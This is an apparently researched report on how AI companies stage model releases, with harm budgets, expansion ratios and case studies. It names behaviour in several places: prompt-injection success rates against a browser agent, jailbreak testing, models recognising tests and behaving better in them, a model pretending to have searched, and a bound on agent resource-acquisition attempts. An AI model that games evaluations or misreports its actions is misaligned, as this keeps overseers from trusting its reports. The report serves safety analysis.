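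Separate budgets prevent this trade, and the next stage is then the largest that stays within all of them. The tolerances add up, so a company that wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding any of three budgets should allow about 1.7% for each. Li and colleagues sketch an alternative that counts each user's worst effect across several measures against a single budget. The SQR rule is looser, since it can recommend widening the release once 80% of the important measures look safe and none looks clearly bad. That may suit a hundred overlapping business measures, but it could let a release expand while the evidence about deaths is still unclear.

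Lost trust is harder to include in a fixed allowance of harm. The method adds up harm user by user, on the assumption that one person's experience does not affect another's. But a single widely reported failure can reduce trust among people who have never used the product.

### When one event can exceed the whole budget

Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, and the budget is $1 million. The first 10,000 users will probably cause no loss, in which case both the average harm and its measured variance are zero. The normal formula would then allow the largest stage available. If that stage added 100,000 users, the chance of at least one loss would be 63%.

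Li and colleagues have a more cautious version for outcomes that are not normally distributed. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and at a tolerance of 0.51% it requires a margin of 14 standard deviations instead of 2.57. But the margin is still zero if the company's model puts the standard deviation at zero, so the larger multiple helps only if the model already includes some chance of disasters that have not happened yet.

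If a single event would exceed the budget, the company can stay within it only by having no such event, so the amount of money in the budget no longer matters. At a known rate of 1 in 100,000, accepting a 0.5% chance of an event allows 500 users whether the budget is $1 million or $1,000. If the rate is unknown, the company must again rely on its prior confidence. Setting money aside to cover losses may not solve the problem either. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) calculates how large a reserve an AI agent needs before it may carry out a given share of its actions. In two of four test domains, even the largest reserve tried was too small to allow 90% of the agent's actions.

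*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many times a developer can use an agent that might complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own resources. Suppose the task has four steps, and testers start the agent at each step ten times and it always fails. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. With these results, the developer can allow 169 attempts, each a single try at one step, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

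The difference arises because forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at each step. At that rate, an agent is very unlikely to succeed four times in a row, but one that keeps its progress can complete the steps one at a time. Both limits are tiny by the standards of a public release. They also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

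## How AI laboratories have widened access

AI companies have released some of their models in stages since 2019, but they publish little of the information needed for a harm budget or a cumulative multiple. They usually describe the first users and promise to add more later. They rarely disclose how many people have access or how much they use it, and none of the announcements below contains a numerical gate. Outsiders can therefore calculate a ratio for only a few steps, and only by counting people or organisations, which is a poor substitute for measuring exposure.

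### GPT-2 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. The version it released in February 2019 had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November, so the model grew by factors of 2.9, 2.2 and then 2.0. These factors shrank, as they do for doses in a cancer trial, although a model's size is only a rough guide to the harm it can do.

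Before releasing the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of text from different versions. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI reasoned that the largest version would add little danger because its text was barely more convincing than what anyone could already produce. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The survey was the better argument because it covered the version OpenAI was about to release, while the record of use covered only weaker ones.

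OpenAI gave more people access to DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, in stages. In April 2022, it limited access to 400 people, about half of them employees. In May it began to admit up to 1,000 more a week, in July it started inviting a million people from its waiting list, and in September it let anyone sign up. Adding 1,000 people a week to the original 400 increases the total by 250% in the first week but by only 11% in the tenth. The July invitations abruptly ended this slowdown in growth.

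OpenAI published a measured rate of misuse before the May step. Of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% had been flagged as possible violations of its rules, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which is at most one confirmed violation in about 6,700 images. A company could use such a rate and a harm budget to calculate the size of its next step, but OpenAI did not explain how it got from this rate to 1,000 people a week.

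### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension started with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, when 11.2% of prompt injections succeeded in the company's tests. Anthropic opened it to everyone on Max, a premium plan, in November and to its other paid plans in December. By November it was reporting that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its newest model with new safeguards, in a test where the attacker adapts to the model's defences. The 0.3% rate reported at general availability in 2026 came from another, harder test, so these percentages probably understate the improvement.

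Anthropic did not publish the number of Max subscribers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the expansion ratio. The ratio matters because the attack success rate has to fall by the same factor to keep daily harm constant. If Max had 100,000 subscribers who all used the extension, the November step would have increased the number of users a hundredfold. Because the success rate fell only elevenfold, users would have suffered about nine times as many successful attacks each day, assuming hostile pages were as common as before.

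### Claude Mythos and the dispute over 120 organisations

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, can find and exploit flaws in software largely by itself. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and offered it to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use. At the model's list price, that would buy 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, so even a group this small could use the model heavily.

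Within weeks Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* said that computing power was "not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government.

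Going from 50 organisations to 120 would have increased the number with access by a factor of 2.4, about the same as one day's step in Apple's schedule for app updates. On 2 June, after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the government and others, it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations instead of 70. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which is an increase by a factor of about 4.

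The statistical difference between the two proposals is small. Suppose the harm is misuse by an approved organisation, every organisation is equally risky, and the next stage lasts as long as the first. To be 95% sure of no such misuse in the next stage, Bishop and colleagues' method requires 89% prior confidence for a total of 120 organisations and 91% for 200. So who the organisations were, and how well they would guard their access, mattered more than whether there were 120 or 200.

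For unauthorised access, the method supports neither number, because there was no incident-free record to build on. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The details remain unclear, and the intruders may not have come in through a partner. But their access showed that the number of organisations on the list was only a minimum for the number of groups that could use the model.

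Anthropic's main evidence for the June step was that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This shows that the model is useful, but not how often anyone misused it. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access, but these did not test whether access should be widened at all.

Anthropic also chose the new partners for their importance. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, and it wanted more organisations from neglected fields such as power, water and healthcare. This is sensible if the aim is to protect critical systems, but it makes the second group quite different from the first. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, so outsiders could not judge how much the two groups differed.

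### One model under two names

In its announcement of 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, and that as far as it knew, no developer, itself included, had built them yet. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

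Anthropic seems to have been able to release Fable to the public partly by accepting less precise safeguards. On 2 June it said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for similar things. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards "conservatively" to release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. These safeguards redirect risky requests to an older model, so the public got a model as capable as Mythos for most work, but not for the cybersecurity work that had made Mythos dangerous.

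This step gave more people access to a less capable system. Anthropic could not learn from the 200 partners' experience whether the new safeguards would stop a determined member of the public, because the partners were using Mythos for the work that the safeguards block. It had to rely on its own tests instead.

On the same day, Anthropic began replacing the partners' Mythos Preview with a stronger model, Mythos 5. The first 50 organisations had used the preview for about eight weeks, or 400 organisation-weeks. The enlarged group of 200, which included those 50, had then used it for at most one week, adding no more than 200 organisation-weeks. At least three-quarters of this use came from the first 50, and there had been little time for problems to emerge among the newcomers. A US export order then interrupted access to both models from 12 June until July, when Mythos 5 returned for a set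 of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Access by application

In October 2026 Anthropic made access to cybersecurity capabilities depend mainly on an application. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work and get models with fewer blocked requests. A Japanese news report, *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), names the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. OpenAI's three levels of cybersecurity access follow the same principle.

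Unlike the stages of a trial, these tiers operate side by side, and nobody moves up because a tier has gone well. A company checks who the applicants are and what they want to do. The number of users can grow through many separate approvals, none of which looks like a step. A company could control the pace by limiting how many applicants it approves each month, in proportion to the amount of incident-free use so far. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such limit.

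Anthropic followed the same pattern when it released the newest versions on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable 5.2 had no limited first stage for customers, so its safety in wide use depended on tests before release and on whatever Anthropic had learned from earlier versions.

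Anthropic also lowered the price. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and are up to 30% faster than their predecessors. Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125, so a vetted organisation with a fixed budget can use the newest Mythos about three times as much. This increases exposure as much as many announced steps do, but nobody presents a price cut as part of a staged release.

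### GPT-5.6 and approval by the government

On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to what it called a small group of trusted partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI expected the list of partners to grow the following week. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's discussion forum, dated the wider release to 9 July, 13 days after the first release.

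OpenAI said it had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work in many situations. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It therefore stayed below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI admitted that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

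The preview also tested the safeguards. A small group of trusted partners can show quite well whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. If the safeguards wrongly block one request in a hundred, a few busy customers will notice within hours. But people whom OpenAI and the government have both checked are unlikely to attempt a crime, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against criminals. OpenAI also had evidence from outside experts, whom it continued to pay to attack the system during the preview.

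Wider access depended on the government's approval, but neither side published the criteria. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the US now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Because the criteria are unknown, it is impossible to say how large a step the evidence justified.

Computing capacity also determined part of the schedule. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of the strongest model in July on chips made by Cerebras, at first only to some customers while it added capacity. A limited release like this can provide evidence about safety, but wider access comes when the hardware is ready.

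### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4

Google began with a smaller, specialised model. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, announced on 21 July that governments and trusted partners would soon be able to use it to find and fix software flaws, with access "expanding over time". On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program with a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 participants.

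Google's programme has 650 partners, 13 times as many as Anthropic's first group, but the numbers are not quite comparable. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* specifies that only some partners get the specialised cybersecurity models, so fewer than 650 have the strongest access. Google checks applicants' backgrounds. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must keep track of who uses it, and may not share or resell it. These rules limit how many people in each organisation can use the models, which a count of organisations does not show.

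Flynn explained that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" in which to strengthen their systems before criminals get similar capabilities. Canary releases and drug trials are staged for a different reason, which is to gather evidence about the product from its first users. If the purpose is to give defenders a head start, the stage has to last until they have repaired the flaws they find, and a month without incidents is no reason to end it. The first users should also be those whose systems most need protection, even though they are a poor sample of later users. Other developers' progress limits how long the window can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

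Google gave cyber defenders first access to its general models too. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Argon on 30 September. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that access would widen once Google was convinced the model was sufficiently robust, with no date beyond "soon". Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reported that the next users would be paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. On 13 October, a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announced that the model was available to everyone. The defenders' stage and any separate stage for Ultra subscribers therefore lasted no more than 13 days in total.

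Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable model, to selected cyber defenders in late October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the next step on 10 November. Google extended access to paying developers and businesses, and to Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). It gave no date for cheaper plans. It also limited subscribers' daily use of Carbon in its search engine and scheduled the developer price to double on 1 December. A daily limit is useful in a staged release because the company can calculate a stage's maximum exposure before it begins.

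### The largest steps followed the shortest waits

The table puts these schedules together. "Unknown" means that the company did not publish enough to calculate the ratio.

| Release and date of step | Change in reach | Ratio in reach | Strength of access | Hold time before the step | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, May, August and November 2019 | None (anyone could download it) | 1 | Model 2.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times larger | About 11, 16 and 11 weeks | Fear of fake text; no strong evidence of misuse |
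| DALL-E 2, May 2022 | From 400 people to 1,000 more a week | 3.5 in the first week, then falling | About the same | 6 weeks | Few images broke the rules |
| DALL-E 2, July 2022 | To a million invitations | Unknown | About the same | 9 weeks | Better safeguards |
| Claude for Chrome, November 2025 | From 1,000 people to all Max subscribers | Unknown | Newer model | 3 months | Fewer attacks succeeded in tests |
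| Mythos Preview, proposed in spring 2026 | From 50 to 120 organisations | 2.4 | Same | A few weeks | White House objected |
| Mythos Preview, 2 June 2026 | From 50 to 200 organisations | 4 | Same | About 8 weeks | Serious flaws found; critical systems need protection |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | From 200 organisations to the public | Unknown | Lower for cybersecurity and biology | 1 week | New safeguards |
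| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | From a small group to the public | Unknown | Same models | 13 days | Tests; government approval |
| Fairwind, 2 September 2026 | From a pilot to at most about 650 partners | Unknown | Newer model | 6 weeks | Head start for defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026 | From a few testers to the public | Unknown | Same model | 13 days | Google judged it robust enough |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | All users at once | No earlier stage | Strong safeguards on | None | Safeguards allow general access |
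| Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November 2026 | From selected defenders to paying customers | Unknown | Same model | About 2 weeks | Defenders first |

The known ratios are modest, but the ratios for moves to the general public are all unknown and almost certainly the largest. Those moves also followed some of the shortest waits. Anthropic took about eight weeks to go from 50 organisations to 200, and one more week to go from 200 organisations to everyone. If the companies were relying mainly on evidence from the earlier stage, they would have waited longer before the larger steps, because a larger step needs a longer record.

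A made-up example shows how little a two-week preview can contribute. A thousand users over 13 days produce 13,000 user-days, which a million users would exceed in 19 minutes. A cumulative multiple of 5 would cover the million users' first hour and a half. After that, the company depends on what it knew before the preview and on how quickly it can respond to problems.

The previews are still useful. They can reveal faults that affect one session in a hundred, give defenders some time to prepare, and let the company check that its monitoring works. But for rare misuse, the justification for a general release has to come from tests of the safeguards, and the companies' announcements suggest that it did.

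### What the written rules require

Company safety frameworks have set ratios for how much a model may grow between tests, rather than for how much access may widen. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). It also required them every three months to catch improvements made after training. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the interval to six months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

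Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning when a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because it tested at every fourfold increase, a model should not be able to go from apparently safe to dangerous without a test in between. A company could apply the same reasoning to access by estimating how much use it could allow before a hidden problem became unacceptable, and keeping each step smaller than that margin. None of these three frameworks did this. OpenAI's 2025 revision lists trust-based access as a possible safeguard, but does not limit how many people a company may trust or how fast it may add them.

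Official guidance does not set the pace of expansion either. The European Code of Practice suggests that companies could run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, and it includes user access among the possible triggers. A company could therefore commit to new tests each time its users double, or only after a hundredfold increase. AI 800-1, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST on preventing misuse of powerful models, asks developers to manage the risk before they deploy, but it sets neither a ratio for each increase in access nor a minimum time to hold at each step.

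Roytburg and Nolan describe the US executive order of 2 June 2026 as an instruction to create a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within it. Officials can test a model during this period, but they get no evidence from ordinary customers, and the order does not limit how many customers may get the model afterwards.

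In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which a company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. That is roughly five to seven times as long as the previews of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon. The wait would apply to the developer's own use, which can be heavy long before the public gets access and which none of the release schedules above covers. But Amodei's proposal has no expansion ratio either. After 90 days, a company could go from a few trial projects to using the model in all of its research.

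## When the next users or the next version differ from the last

An expansion ratio compares the amount of future use with the amount of past use. It is a good guide only if the two kinds of use are alike, and in AI releases they often differ. Companies tend to start with vetted organisations and then admit the public, and they often change the model between stages.

### The assumption behind every ratio

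The argument for expanding after a clean stage runs roughly as follows:

1. The company noticed no incidents in the last stage, and would have noticed any that occurred.
2. The incident rate in that stage was therefore probably low.
3. The rate will be the same in the next stage.
4. A next stage of limited size will therefore probably cause few incidents.

The claim that the company would notice incidents is false if they look like ordinary use, as successful prompt injections can. Inferring a low incident rate requires enough exposure, and the rule of three gives the amount needed. But no amount of exposure can show that the rate will stay the same, because that depends on users and versions the company has not yet observed.

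Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, use a formula that separates the two things that can change:

incident rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

Each t is the share of uses that belong to a particular type, and each q is the chance that a use of that type ends in an incident. New users change the shares, a new version changes the chances, and new permissions can change both and add new types of use.

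Suppose 1% of tasks are hard and go wrong once in 1,000 times, while the rest go wrong once in a million. The overall rate is about one incident in 91,000 tasks. If 10% of the next users' tasks are hard, the rate rises to one in 9,900, even though the system is the same. Tripling the number of tasks would then result in about 28 times as many incidents.

### Who comes first

This problem is smallest in a canary release, because the first users are a random sample of the later ones. The shares are therefore about the same at every stage, apart from differences due to chance and the time of day or year.

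Early drug trials can make a drug look safer or more harmful than it will be for later patients, because the first people to take it differ from those patients. Healthy volunteers have no serious illness and usually take few other medicines, so patients may react worse to the same dose. First trials of cancer drugs usually enrol very ill people, who may tolerate a drug less well than later patients do, so the results may be too pessimistic. In either case, the developer normally runs larger trials in the intended patients before selling the drug.

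AI companies often skip that intermediate stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model was going to a limited set of organisations that day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Organisations that a company selects are likely to be better behaved than the public, so the record of their use understates the risk of public misuse.

### What vetted partners can show

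Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would misuse a system, each succeeding once a month, and the company's vetting keeps all of them out. The company gives 10,000 vetted people access for a year and sees no misuse in 120,000 person-months. If someone wrongly applied the rule of three to the public, the upper bound would be one case per 40,000 person-months, or 25 a month among a million users, but the true number would be 100. After ten years without misuse, the bound would fall to 2.5 a month, while the true number would be unchanged.

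The partners would have had a clean record whatever the rate of misuse among the public. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that was certain whatever the rate should not change anyone's estimate of it, so the partners' record cannot put an upper limit on public misuse, however many months they go without an incident.

Real vetting is imperfect, but a vetted group is still unlikely to include a misuser unless it is very large. If one member of the public in 10,000 is a misuser and vetting excludes 99% of misusers, about one vetted person in a million is a misuser. The company would then need about 3 million vetted people for a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 30,000 randomly chosen members of the public. Keeping the same people for longer does not add new misusers.

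The partners' record is much better evidence about accidents and product faults, which don't depend on bad intentions. If partners complete 2 million tasks without the system corrupting a file, the rate of that fault is probably below 1.5 per million, and it should be for the public too if their tasks are similar. Partners may even set harder tasks. But experts may catch an agent that is about to delete the wrong folder, whereas a beginner might approve the deletion.

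### When the version changes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor 75 days later, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In October, OpenAI updated two other models without changing their names (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). A year of use recorded under one name may therefore cover several different systems.

The same model can be put to use in a new setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company began using Astra in late September to power "dots", agents that are always on. If Astra caused no problems when people asked it questions, that is only weak evidence that it will cause none as an agent working unattended. In an update to the same document, OpenAI warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

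A new version can also be worse than the old one. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, found an example before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave the group several variants of the model, including one without the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that this variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders, although earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The classifiers had blocked all the requests throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly where someone bypassed the classifiers or had permission to work without them.

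Smaller changes are common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's instructions.

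### Carrying old evidence forward

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues find this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They extend conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind confidence bootstrapping, so that an old record can count as evidence if the assessor states how likely it is that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

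*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer traffic scenarios. They are 80% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

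The reported confidence is 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. In these calculations, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

These confidence figures seem too high for the stated assumptions. The method is supposed to guarantee them for every prior consistent with those assumptions, but the 1,000 imaginary cars below fit all the assumptions and give lower confidence. In each season, 800 of the cars fail in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 900 are no worse in summer than in winter. The last three columns give the number of cars expected to have no failures after 200 summer scenarios and the stated number of winter ones.

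| Cars | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | No winter record | 1,000 winter scenarios | 10,000 winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 686 | 621 | 252 |
| 100 | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 100 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 82 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of remaining cars that meet the summer target** | | | **83%** | **85%** | **76%** |

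So the guarantee after 1,000 winter scenarios can't be above 85%. More winter driving eventually lowers it, because the cars most likely to get through a very long winter are those that never fail in winter, and in this example those cars are too dangerous in summer. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in their calculations. Their assumptions allow a system to be very unreliable in the new situation precisely when it is very reliable in the old one, and a long record in the old situation gives that possibility more weight.

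For an AI release, the hard part is justifying the claim that the new situation is no worse than the last. When a company moves from vetted partners to the public, the claim is plainly false for misuse, so the partners' record doesn't count as evidence under the method. For a new version, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made systems worse. If one in ten past updates weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks, a company could be at most 90% confident that the next one won't. One of their other examples is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, which can usually only remove failures. Retraining a model can also add new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to later work.

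### Models that recognise tests

Much of the confidence behind a release comes from tests, but real use is a different setting. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it, the tests will make the model look safer than it is.

In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported still more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

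Current models can easily recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the test records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A perfect test record might therefore come from a model that always behaves well or from one that behaves well only in tests.

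This doubt should make the next step smaller. If doubts about the tests lower a team's prior confidence from 0.92 to 0.82, the cumulative multiple that Bishop and colleagues' method allows at 95% confidence falls from 5 to 1. The step should shrink most for harms that depend on the model's behavior, and less for a fault in an ordinary program that runs alongside it.

### Making the stages more alike

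A company can include a random sample of ordinary users in an early stage, alongside its vetted partners. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though that person may not try anything during the stage. Sampling this way is reasonable when the possible harm is spam or minor fraud. But if even one person could cause a catastrophe, the company would be taking the risk it wants to measure.

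Adversarial testers can stand in for the public in such cases, because the company can watch them and contain what they produce. If they make 3,000 independent attempts at misuse without success, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A hundred misusers who each make ten attempts a month would then succeed about once a month at most. This calculation requires an estimate of the number of misusers, and it assumes that the testers are as skilled and persistent as the misusers. OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that the model had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

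To predict how a new version will behave, a company can replay old conversations with it. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. When misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether they would rise or fall 84% of the time. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

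But for GPT-5.4, the method was not reliably better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which may be fixable. A harder problem is that old conversations contain few requests that use a new ability.

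After any change, the next step should be smaller. One rough method is to give earlier tasks less weight. Suppose a team has completed 300,000 clean tasks, allows each stage to be up to five times its total record so far, and counts tasks on the old version at a tenth. Its record shrinks to 30,000 tasks, so the next stage may contain 150,000 instead of 1.5 million. If that stage is clean, the record rises to 180,000 and the following stage may contain 900,000. The change therefore delays the release by a little more than one stage.

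Frequent changes slow a release much more. If a team changes the system before every stage and counts old exposure at a fraction w of its full value, each permitted stage is w(1 + k) times the size of the last. With k = 5 and w = 0.1, each stage is only 0.6 times the size of the last. For the same k, stages can grow only if w is more than 1/6. A company that retrains its model before every stage and still expands quickly is therefore relying mostly on its tests.

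Making one change at a time also helps. A company could first give a new version to a random half of its existing users and compare them with the rest to measure the effect of the version. It could then admit new users to that version, and any further rise in incidents would probably come from them. This takes an extra stage, but both stages add to the record of the new version. The company should also log the version, permissions and type of user with every task. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records with too little detail about failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

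## Rare and slow harms that a small stage can miss

A stage can miss a harm that is rare or slow to appear. A rare harm has a low, constant chance of occurring in each use, so finding it takes more uses. A slow harm appears only after a person has used the product for a long time, so finding it takes more time.

Suppose a harm strikes at random once in every 100,000 user-days. A stage of 300,000 user-days has a 95% chance of including at least one case, whether 10,000 people have access for 30 days or 300 people have access for 1,000 days. Now suppose the harm affects one user in ten, but only after six months of use. The 30-day stage will miss it, but about 30 of the 300 people in the 1,000-day stage will suffer it. If a harm is both rare and slow, affecting one user in 10,000 after six months, a company needs about 30,000 people for six months, or 5.5 million user-days, to have a 95% chance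 of seeing a case.

### What drug trials can find

The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives the usual size and length of each phase of drug testing. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule of three to a group of the size in brackets, assuming everyone in it takes the drug.

| Phase | People | Length | Rarest effect with a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
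| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | 1 in 33 (100 people) |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 1 in 100 (300 people) |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 1 in 1,000 (3,000 people) |
| 4, after approval | Several thousand | Varies | 1 in 1,700 (5,000 people) |

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out ICH E1, a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the US agreed on for drugs meant to be taken for more than six months to treat conditions that don't threaten life. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take the drug in total, 300–600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%. Trials are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

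The groups shrink as the periods lengthen because most adverse reactions first occur within a few months. The guideline says information about their timing is incomplete, and it calls for a larger or longer study if animal tests or related drugs suggest that harm may come late. Developers may also need to study more people when the benefit is small, or when only a few of those treated will benefit, as with some preventive treatments for healthy people.

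### The RotaShield vaccine

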